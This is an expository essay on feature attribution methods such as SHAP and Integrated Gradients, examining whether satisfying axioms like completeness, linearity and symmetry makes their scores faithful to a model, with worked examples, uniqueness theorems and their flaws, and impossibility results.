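# Does satisfying axioms make an explanation method faithful to the model?

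## What is a feature attribution, and what would make it faithful?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that explains one output of a machine-learning model. Each number represents how much one input feature, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, contributed to that output. Modern models combine so many features that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it, so attributions have become a common way to summarise how a model produced a particular output. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, a developer to find the cause of an error, and a lender to give reasons for refusing credit.

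Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, appeared in 2017. Their designers justified them largely with axioms, properties that a method must have for every model and every input. Economists have judged price indexes, the formulas behind inflation figures, in much the same way for over a century. In both fields, people can reasonably ask whether a formula with desirable properties also gives numbers they should believe.

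### The model, the input and the baseline

A feature attribution for a model f and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a vector of scores φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), where φᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the output f(x). The output is a single number, such as a credit score or the probability of one class. Most attribution methods measure contributions relative to a baseline x′, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever x contains. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an image classifier.

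A small linear model shows how the methods work. Let f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the scores for x₁ and x₂ together have to account for a difference of 5.

### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed:

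φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In the example this gives (3, 2), the model's coefficients. A gradient describes small changes around x and takes no account of how large a feature is. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of a saver's capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is far larger for the second investment, which is the right answer for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. Suppose, though, that the saver had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The first then accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature gives these amounts, and the method takes its name, gradient × input, from that step:

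φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

For the linear model at (1, 1) the answer is again (3, 2).

Both formulas use the gradient at x alone, and a model can be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one feature whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, although moving it from a baseline of 0 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients (IG), the method they propose, avoids this by moving the input along a straight line from baseline to input and adding up the gradients on the way:

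φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature network, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In the linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere and IG returns (3, 2). A program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

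The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. A game is a function v that gives the amount v(S) that each group of players S can earn. Let the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average, over all possible orders, of the amount by which the total rises when that player joins. For n players this equals

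φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

To apply the Shapley value to a model, we treat the features as players and decide what the model outputs when some of them are "absent". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes a simple option called baseline Shapley, in which the features in S keep their values from x and the others take their baseline values. In the linear model, x₁ adds 3 and x₂ adds 2 regardless of which joins first, so the scores are again (3, 2).

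Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. This expectation is hard to compute, so their approximations commonly treat the features as independent and fill in the absent ones from background data. The baseline is then a distribution of inputs rather than a single input. For a linear model with weights wᵢ and independent features, SHAP gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where the feature's average value replaces x′ᵢ. Exact calculation requires the value of every possible group of features, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put its practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, most programs estimate the attributions by sampling.

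*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME, a year before SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with one particular choice of weights, the same kind of regression computes Shapley values.

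### Five axioms and their appeal

*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), as 3 + 2 = 5 does in the example. This is appealing because it leaves none of the difference in output unassigned. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the size of the output and not just the top label, as when a model sets insurance premiums. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

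The *dummy axiom* requires a method to give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output, whatever values the other features take. This matters when checking whether a lending model uses a protected characteristic, because a method that violates the axiom could give a nonzero score to a characteristic the model ignores.

*Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution already forces a linear form on the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model has.

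*Symmetry* applies when swapping two features never changes the output. If the two also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores, because the output depends on both in the same way.

*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. Training can produce different weights for the same function depending on its initialisation, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for an explanation to change for that reason. But a method that satisfies the axiom can only describe how outputs depend on inputs, not the internal steps by which a particular network computes them, a limitation that the axiom's defenders seldom discuss.

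Lundberg and Lee use a somewhat different list for SHAP. "Local accuracy" is a form of completeness, and "missingness" requires a score of zero for features that are absent from the input. "Consistency" requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall.

### Where the methods agree, and where they stop agreeing

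The answer (3, 2) recurred because three axioms require it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity together determine the attributions for every linear model. In the model 3x₁, the feature x₂ has no effect, so the dummy axiom gives it zero, and completeness leaves 3 for x₁. In the model 2x₂, the same steps give 2 to x₂. Linearity then adds the two results. The argument also works for curved functions, provided that the model is a sum of functions of one feature each.

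In the linear case, each feature's score also equals the drop in output when that feature returns to its baseline. Returning x₁ to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. Returning x₂ lowers it by 2, and returning both lowers it by 5. Moving x₁ only halfway to its baseline lowers the output by 1.5, half of x₁'s score.

Attribution methods can disagree when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), IG and baseline Shapley both give (½, ½), while gradient × input gives (1, 1). Resetting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does resetting both. Gradient × input therefore gives the correct effect of resetting each feature alone, but its scores sum to 2, twice the effect of resetting both. The scores from the other two methods sum to the correct joint effect but understate the effect of resetting either feature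 alone. The attributions also depend on the baseline. If it is (1, 0), IG gives (0, 1), because only x₂ has changed. The model f = x₁²x₂ separates all three methods. With baseline (0, 0), gradient × input gives (2, 1), IG gives (⅔, ⅓) and baseline Shapley still gives (½, ½), although resetting features to 0 has the same effects as before.

No other formula could fix this. Each of the three possible resets lowers the output by 1, so the two scores would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. With n features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible resets but only n scores to describe them. Ancona and colleagues prove a similar result for five methods, including gradient × input and IG. All five predict the effect of removing every possible set of features if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case they all give the same scores.

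Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that on a smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity equals a gradient multiplied by (x − x′), plus a remainder. If small changes to the model make only small changes to the scores, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature. This limit may be small for a nearly linear model, but it allows a large remainder for a strongly curved one.

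### What faithfulness means

An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores correctly describe the model's behaviour, regardless of what people think of them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting predictions with sensible-looking highlights and doubting the others, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that misdescribes the model.

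Faithfulness is also different from truth about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with atheism, but the explanation was valuable because it exposed a model that nobody should have trusted. Sarpong and Commey add that attribution scores are causal effects only under certain assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. For example, a high score for income in a lending model does not show that a pay rise would make anyone more likely to repay.

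A definition from August 2026 makes the relation precise enough to test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. An intervention is a deliberate change, such as replacing one word of the input with a blank. They set two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
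- Validity: the interventions put the model in states that its training prepared it for.

In the linear example, where the interventions reset features to 0, agreement is perfect. But the formula for f isn't enough to establish validity, which also depends on the training data. If that data contained nothing like (0, 1), the model's output there is extrapolation, and even an exact prediction of it is little evidence of how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. Madsen and colleagues find that gradient methods tend to fail agreement, because they measure tiny changes where users care about large ones. They also find that SHAP and other methods that replace features tend to fail validity, because the replacements are often unlike anything in the training data.

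The team works at Guide Labs, which trains language models to meet these conditions, so it has an interest in a strict standard that ordinary models seldom reach. But researchers elsewhere had already raised the concern behind the validity condition. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a classifier's score may drop after someone alters pixels simply because the network has never seen such an image. The tolerance addresses a complaint from Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of repeatedly proving that a method is not perfectly faithful.

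From here on, faithfulness means agreement and validity, with changes to the input as the interventions. Others define it differently. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, refer to the model's "reasoning process", which may include internal steps. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight formal criteria from the literature and prove that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace these conflicts to the fact that a vector of scores can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out the few that matter. In their view, the right reading has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

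Feature attributions can serve a legal purpose. Lenders in the United States who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and official guidance requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Shanklin and colleagues study a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure computes baseline Shapley scores for the applicant, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline, and gives the factors with the largest scores as the reasons. If the scores don't accurately reflect the model, the applicant gets the wrong reasons and may spend months trying to improve a factor that mattered little to the decision.

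### The argument from axioms to trust

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they lacked a reliable experimental test for attribution methods. If the output fails to drop after someone alters the highest-scoring pixels, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural image, and they found no way to tell which. Comparing the scores with boxes that people have drawn around the object is no more reliable, since a classifier may legitimately use the background.

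The resulting argument starts from the premise that a good attribution method ought to have completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance. IG and baseline Shapley provably have these properties for every suitable model, not only for those that have been tested. The conclusion is that their scores can be trusted as an account of what the model does. People often strengthen the argument with uniqueness theorems, which state that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi report that people usually justify the Shapley value by citing such a theorem. Much of the argument's appeal is practical, because a user who accepts the axioms need not study the formula. Lundberg and Lee open their paper by saying that correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust".

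Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) write in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the relevance of the Shapley axioms to feature attribution "remains debatable", and Taimeskhanov and Garreau would keep only linearity from the usual list. Even if all five axioms are desirable, inferring that a method is faithful because it satisfies them requires another premise, that such a method also predicts, closely enough, what the model does when its inputs change. There is a short proof of this premise for linear models, but the models that people want explained are hardly ever linear.

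## Do the axioms single out one method?

### Shapley's theorem for games

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a game's total among its players satisfies four axioms. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists them as completeness, the dummy axiom, symmetry and additivity, which is linearity for plain sums. They apply to the players in a game instead of the features of a model, so the dummy axiom, for instance, gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group.

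The usual proof builds every game out of simple ones. In each simple game, a group of players earns an amount c if it includes every member of a chosen set T, and earns nothing otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. Members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and completeness fixes each share at c divided by the size of T. Every other game is a sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity determines the shares there too.

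Suppose player 1 earns 3 alone, player 2 earns 2 alone, and together they earn 9. This game is the sum of three simpler ones: a game worth 3 whenever player 1 takes part, a game worth 2 whenever player 2 takes part, and a game worth 4 only when both do. The players split the 4 equally, so player 1 gets 3 + 2 = 5 and player 2 gets 2 + 2 = 4. Averaging over the two joining orders gives the same result, since player 1 adds 3 when joining first and 7 when joining second, an average of 5.

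### Turning a model into a game

The proof takes the game v as given, but a model f doesn't come with one. Someone has to choose how to represent absent features, and Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways to make it:

- Single baseline: one reference input supplies the absent values, as in baseline Shapley.
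- Marginal distribution: absent features take their values from an input drawn at random from background data, regardless of the values of the present features. v(S) is the average output over many draws.
- Conditional distribution: v(S) is the average output over only those inputs that share x's values for the features in S, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP.

Each choice produces a different game. Shapley's theorem gives one set of scores for each game but does not determine which game to use. The marginal and conditional versions are the same when the features are statistically independent, which is rare in real data.

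When features are correlated, the conditional game can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the inputs have two features, x and y, and the model computes y². Nearly all inputs (x, y) are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, with a very rare input at (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Because x equals 5 only when y does, the average output given x = 5 is also 25. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes about 22.5, and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets a score of about 11.25.

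This breaks no axiom of Shapley's. The dummy axiom in the theorem concerns players who add nothing to v, and x does add something to v, because it carries information about y. The version for models concerns features that have no effect on f, and conditional SHAP violates it. Rozenfeld gives a formula that shows by how much. Take a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Conditional SHAP gives x₁ the score

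φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores x₁ (β₁ = 0), the score is (ρ/2)β₂x₁, which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated or x₁ is at its mean.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements, using data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, yet conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also point out that when no two patients share an exact value for any feature, conditional SHAP gives all ten features equal scores, whatever the model. Any one value then identifies the patient, so the first feature added receives the whole difference, and each feature comes first equally often across the orders being averaged. A tiny amount of noise in the measurements can cause this. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones helps, but the scores then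 depend on how similar the patients have to be.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compare four games on a single prediction. A moving company evaluates applicants on two yes-or-no features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. In the background data, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. The table gives the scores for a man who lifts well, for whom both models output 1.

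| Source of the absent features' values | Recommends all men: male | Recommends all men: lifting | Recommends men who lift well: male | Recommends men who lift well: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Background data, each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values, equally often | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

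All of these are exact Shapley values. In the conditional game, the first model seems to use sex and lifting ability equally, but it discriminates on sex alone. The second model treats its two features identically, but three of the four games give far more credit to lifting. This is because 90% of people in the background data are male and only half lift well, so being male does little to distinguish this applicant from the others. Merrick and Taly conclude that a score contrasts the input with a set of reference inputs, and that users should choose that set to suit their question.

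Anyone who wants the scores to predict how the model responds to changes has a reason to reject the conditional game. A score of 0.05 for lifting would wrongly predict that changing it affects the first model's output. Rozenfeld, of the lender Capital One, defends the marginal game on causal grounds. Filling in absent features without regard to the present ones is equivalent to intervening on the model's inputs by setting the present features and leaving the rest alone.

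The marginal game has a different weakness because it can run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, where the output may be only extrapolation. Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem that better methods can reduce. It is more serious for faithfulness, since such inputs fail the validity condition. Others still prefer the conditional game, at least when the aim is to study relationships in the data rather than the model itself.

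Even with a single baseline, the user has considerable freedom in choosing it. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets a score of zero and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change. Changing the baseline this way changes what the scores explain, but they still satisfy the same axioms.

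### Two answers for x₁²x₂

Even after the user chooses a baseline, a single-baseline game includes only the model's outputs with each feature set to either its baseline or its input value. IG also depends on the model's behavior between those values, which is why the two methods gave different scores for f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0).

For baseline Shapley, the values of the game are f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. Whichever feature joins second adds 1, so each gets ½.

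For IG, the straight line from baseline to input passes through the points (α, α). The gradient there is 2x₁x₂ = 2α² for the first feature and x₁² = α² for the second:

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = ⅔

φ₂ = ∫₀¹ α² dα = ⅓

Both methods satisfy all five axioms from the previous section, including symmetry. Shapley's theorem requires equal shares in the game because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable there. They aren't interchangeable in the model, so symmetry as a requirement on models doesn't apply to them.

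Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, for products of powers, baseline Shapley divides the output equally among the features that appear, while IG divides it in proportion to their exponents. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and baseline Shapley gives it half. Whether the equal split is naive, as they call it, depends on how the user plans to change the features. In x₁²x₂, resetting either feature to 0 removes the whole output, which fits equal scores. But halving x₁ lowers the output by 75%, while halving x₂ lowers it by only 50%, which fits a larger score for x₁.

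The two methods are closely related, since both can be derived from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a construction that divides each feature's move from baseline to input into m equal steps, treats every step as a separate player, and adds up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For f = x₁²x₂, this gives x₁ a score of (4m − 1)/(6m). With one step the score is ½, as in baseline Shapley. With two steps it is 7/12, with ten it is 0.65, and as m grows it approaches IG's ⅔.

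Infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry on models with continuous features. Averaging the scores of the two methods in any fixed proportion gives another method that satisfies all four axioms.

To separate the two, Sundararajan and Najmi add further axioms. Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They part on two others:

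- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature's value must never lower its score. Baseline Shapley satisfies this and IG does not.
- Proportionality: if the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. IG satisfies this and baseline Shapley does not.

IG violates demand monotonicity on the model min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of two features. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and x₂ = 1. At x₁ = 0.9, the first feature is the smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so IG gives it the whole output of 0.9. At x₁ = 1.1, the second feature is the smaller all along the line, so the first feature's score falls to 0, even though raising that feature increased the output. Under Baseline Shapley, the first feature's score rises continuously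 from 0.45 to 0.5.

The function (x₁ + x₂)³ shows how the two methods differ on proportionality. At (5, 1), the output is 216. IG divides it into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. A user with no opinion on whether scores should be proportional or monotone has no axiomatic reason to prefer either method.

### Corrections to the case for SHAP

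Lundberg and Lee claimed that SHAP's three axioms (local accuracy, missingness and consistency) suffice for uniqueness, and that symmetry is redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the model x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0). Their counterexample is a method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and scores each by how much the output rises when it is added. The output stays at 0 until x₃ is added, so the scores are (0, 0, 1). This method satisfies all three axioms, but its scores differ from the Shapley values, which are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With symmetry as an additional axiom, the Shapley values are the unique solution.

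The other correction concerns Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks that applies the Shapley value to one layer at a time and combines the results. If a network computes the same product as (x₁x₂)x₃, multiplying the first two features in one layer and the third in the next, Deep SHAP gives half the output to x₃ and splits the other half equally between x₁ and x₂, for scores of (¼, ¼, ½). A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gets (½, ¼, ¼). Both networks compute the same function, so Deep SHAP violates implementation invariance, and it violates symmetry in both cases. Applying baseline Shapley to the whole network gives each feature ⅓ and satisfies both axioms, but loses the computational shortcut of working layer by layer.

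### Corrections to the case for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that IG is unique, and both steps had gaps. They considered path methods, which follow a path from baseline to input and credit each feature with the changes in output that its own movement causes. Every path method satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity. The first step was that path methods are essentially the only methods that satisfy all three, and the second was that the straight line used by IG is the only path that preserves symmetry.

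The first step relied on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about cost-sharing, in which customers divide the cost of a joint service. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. Friedman assumed that the cost never falls when a customer demands more and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall when a feature's value rises, and attribution scores can be negative.

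It is easy to construct another method that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry. One example is five times IG's scores minus four times baseline Shapley's, which satisfies all four because both methods do and the weights, 5 and −4, sum to 1. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), it gives (4/3, −1/3). The score for x₂ is negative, although raising x₂ from its baseline of 0 to 1 never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such methods with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom added, the only remaining methods are path methods in which each feature moves in one direction, and averages of them.

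Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the second step. Symmetry only constrains features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A path that is straight in those cases and bends in all others still preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas concede that their example is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines in practice.

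Baseline Shapley is a more natural alternative to IG. It averages the attributions along n! paths, one for each order of the features, with each path changing one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that such averages also satisfy the axioms. So even without the gaps, the original theorem would establish that IG is unique only among methods that use a single path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn now provide four sound characterisations of IG:

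- Among path methods whose features each move in one direction, only IG satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.
- Only IG satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
- Only IG satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and an axiom called symmetric monotonicity.
- Only IG satisfies linearity, divides products of powers in proportion to their exponents, and gives scores for a model that are the limit of its scores for the model's polynomial approximations.

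The last comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it starts from IG's own answer for products of powers. Symmetric monotonicity is more informative, because it constrains the scores without saying what they are. It compares feature i in a model F with feature j in a model G. Suppose that F is never steeper in xᵢ than G is in xⱼ, anywhere between baseline and input:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ

Then the scores per unit of change must have the same order:

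φᵢ(F)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ φⱼ(G)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

A feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution. The theorem holds for analytic models, which are smooth functions that polynomials can approximate to any accuracy. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have kinks where the slope is undefined. For these networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the condition in terms of small differences.

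The example x₁²x₂ shows how the axiom forces IG's answer. Its slope with respect to x₂ is x₁², which is also the slope of a second model, x₁³/3, with respect to x₁. The inequality therefore holds in both directions, and the two inputs must get equal scores. The second model uses only x₁, so the dummy axiom and completeness give x₁ the model's whole output at (1, 1), which is ⅓. So x₂ must also get ⅓ in the original model, and completeness leaves ⅔ for x₁. Similar comparisons fix the scores for all polynomials, and through them for all analytic models.

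Baseline Shapley gives x₂ a score of ½ here, which violates the axiom. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and they suggest treating the more distinctive axioms as descriptions of when IG is the better choice.

### How tightly the axioms bind nearly linear models

When the model is almost linear, the three axioms that both methods share allow them to disagree only slightly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a bound on this disagreement. They write a smooth model as the sum of a constant, a linear part that matches the model's gradient at x, and a remainder R for the curvature. By linearity, a method can score each part separately. The constant gets zero, and the linear part gets the gradient multiplied by (x − x′), which is gradient × input if the baseline x′ is zero. Any disagreement between methods must come from the scores for R.

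To limit those scores, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume a form of continuity. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ, their scores must differ by at most L × δ for some constant L. They scale each of the d features to lie between 0 and 1. Let M be the largest size that the Hessian, the matrix of the model's second derivatives, reaches on these inputs. R is then never larger than dM/2, which gives the bound

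‖φ − ∇f(x) × (x − x′)‖ ≤ LdM/2

where the multiplication goes feature by feature. A linear model has M = 0, so the scores match exactly.

For x₁²x₂, by contrast, M is about 3.24 and L is 2 for baseline Shapley, so the bound is about 6.5. The distance between baseline Shapley's (½, ½) and gradient × input's (2, 1) is about 1.6, and the output changes by only 1, so a bound of 6.5 excludes hardly any answer someone might propose.

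IG doesn't generally satisfy the continuity condition. Suppose we add the ripple 0.01 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model with two features. The output never changes by more than 0.01, and it doesn't change at all at (0, 0) or (1, 1). But the ripple is steepest along the straight line between those points, so it raises IG's score for x₁ by 100 and lowers its score for x₂ by 100. The theorem therefore doesn't cover IG, although its conclusion still holds for IG and can be shown more simply. In a model with little curvature, the gradient hardly changes along the line, and on the same scaled inputs the gap between IG and ∇f(x) × (x − x′) is at most M√d/2.

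Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose extending their result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks. But the closer the smoothed network comes to the original, the more sharply it curves where the kinks were, so M grows and the bound weakens. The bound is most useful for smooth, nearly linear models, where attribution methods are least necessary.

Some natural changes to the axioms lead to contradictions. For example, requiring the scores to add up to f(x) itself, to avoid choosing a baseline, contradicts the dummy axiom, so completeness needs something to compare the output with. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects the output. The dummy axiom then gives every feature a score of zero, and the scores can't add up to 5.

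Making the dummy axiom local fails as well. A local version would give zero to any feature that has no effect near x. In the one-feature network from the previous section, whose output rises to 1 and then stays flat, the feature would score 0 at x = 2, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1. Symmetry cannot be made much stronger either. If interchangeable features had to get equal scores even when their values differ, both features in the model x₁ + x₂ would score 2 at the input (3, 1), but the other axioms require scores of 3 and 1.

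### Attributions between a network's layers

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks must also choose an attribution method, which they use to measure how strongly a unit in one layer influences a unit in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that five axioms select IG for this purpose: implementation invariance, completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity, and consistency under coordinate transformations. The last is specific to hidden layers.

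A model's inputs are usually separate features with their own meanings, such as age and income. A hidden layer's activations, the numbers its units output, form a vector that researchers can describe in any coordinate system. If they rotate the coordinates until this vector lies along a single axis, the fifth axiom requires that axis to receive the whole attribution and the others to receive zero, because the vector has no component along them.

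The post's proof starts with Friedman's theorem, which reduces the candidates to path methods and their averages. It then constructs a function for which every path except the straight line gives a positive score to some direction at right angles to the activation. No path gives that direction a negative score, so averaging can't cancel the positive scores, and only the straight line is left. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), from the same project, cites this uniqueness as the reason for using IG to measure interactions between layers.

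The argument has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues identified, since it applies Friedman's theorem to functions that can fall as well as rise. Adding non-decreasing positivity would be the obvious repair. The fifth axiom also has a problem. The proof keeps the path fixed while the coordinates rotate, but the axiom as worded doesn't require this. If someone recomputes baseline Shapley in the rotated coordinates, with a baseline of zero, every coordinate but one is already at its baseline value. Those coordinates add nothing and the remaining one gets all the attribution, so baseline Shapley satisfies the axiom. To exclude it, the axiom would have to require that the path not depend on the coordinates, which is true of the straight line but not of Shapley's one-coordinate-at-a-time paths. That is a reasonable requirement for hidden layers, but it comes much closer to requiring the straight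 line directly.

Apollo Research modestly describes IG as "a decent attribution method" in the post's title, and one commenter rejected completeness altogether. The post also leaves the choice of baseline open. Using a layer's average activation as the baseline causes trouble when researchers trace attributions through several layers. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is −1 half the time and 1 the other half has an average input of 0 and an average output of ½. The unit outputs 0 when its input is 0, so when its input is 1, the attributions to the earlier layer add up to 1 − 0 = 1, but the unit's own activation is only ½ above its baseline.

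## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Uniqueness theorems show which formulas satisfy a list of axioms, but not how much a user can learn about a model from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, may be no better than a coin toss for learning how a model responds to small changes in its input.

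### One score for opposite slopes

The problem already appears in models with a single feature t. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness alone then determines the score, because the only feature must account for the whole difference f(1) − f(0). Consider three models:

- The straight model is f(t) = t.
- The peaked model climbs from 0 at t = 0 to 2 at t = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at t = 1.
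- The dipped model falls from 2 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 0.5, and equals t from there on.

| Model | Output at baseline | Output at input | Score | Slope at input | Output at t = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| Peaked | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Dipped | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1.1 |

The straight and peaked models have the same score, but a slight increase in t raises the straight model's output and lowers the peaked model's. The straight and dipped models are identical above t = 0.5, but their scores have opposite signs. Someone who takes the sign of the score to show whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output would be right about the straight model and wrong about the other two.

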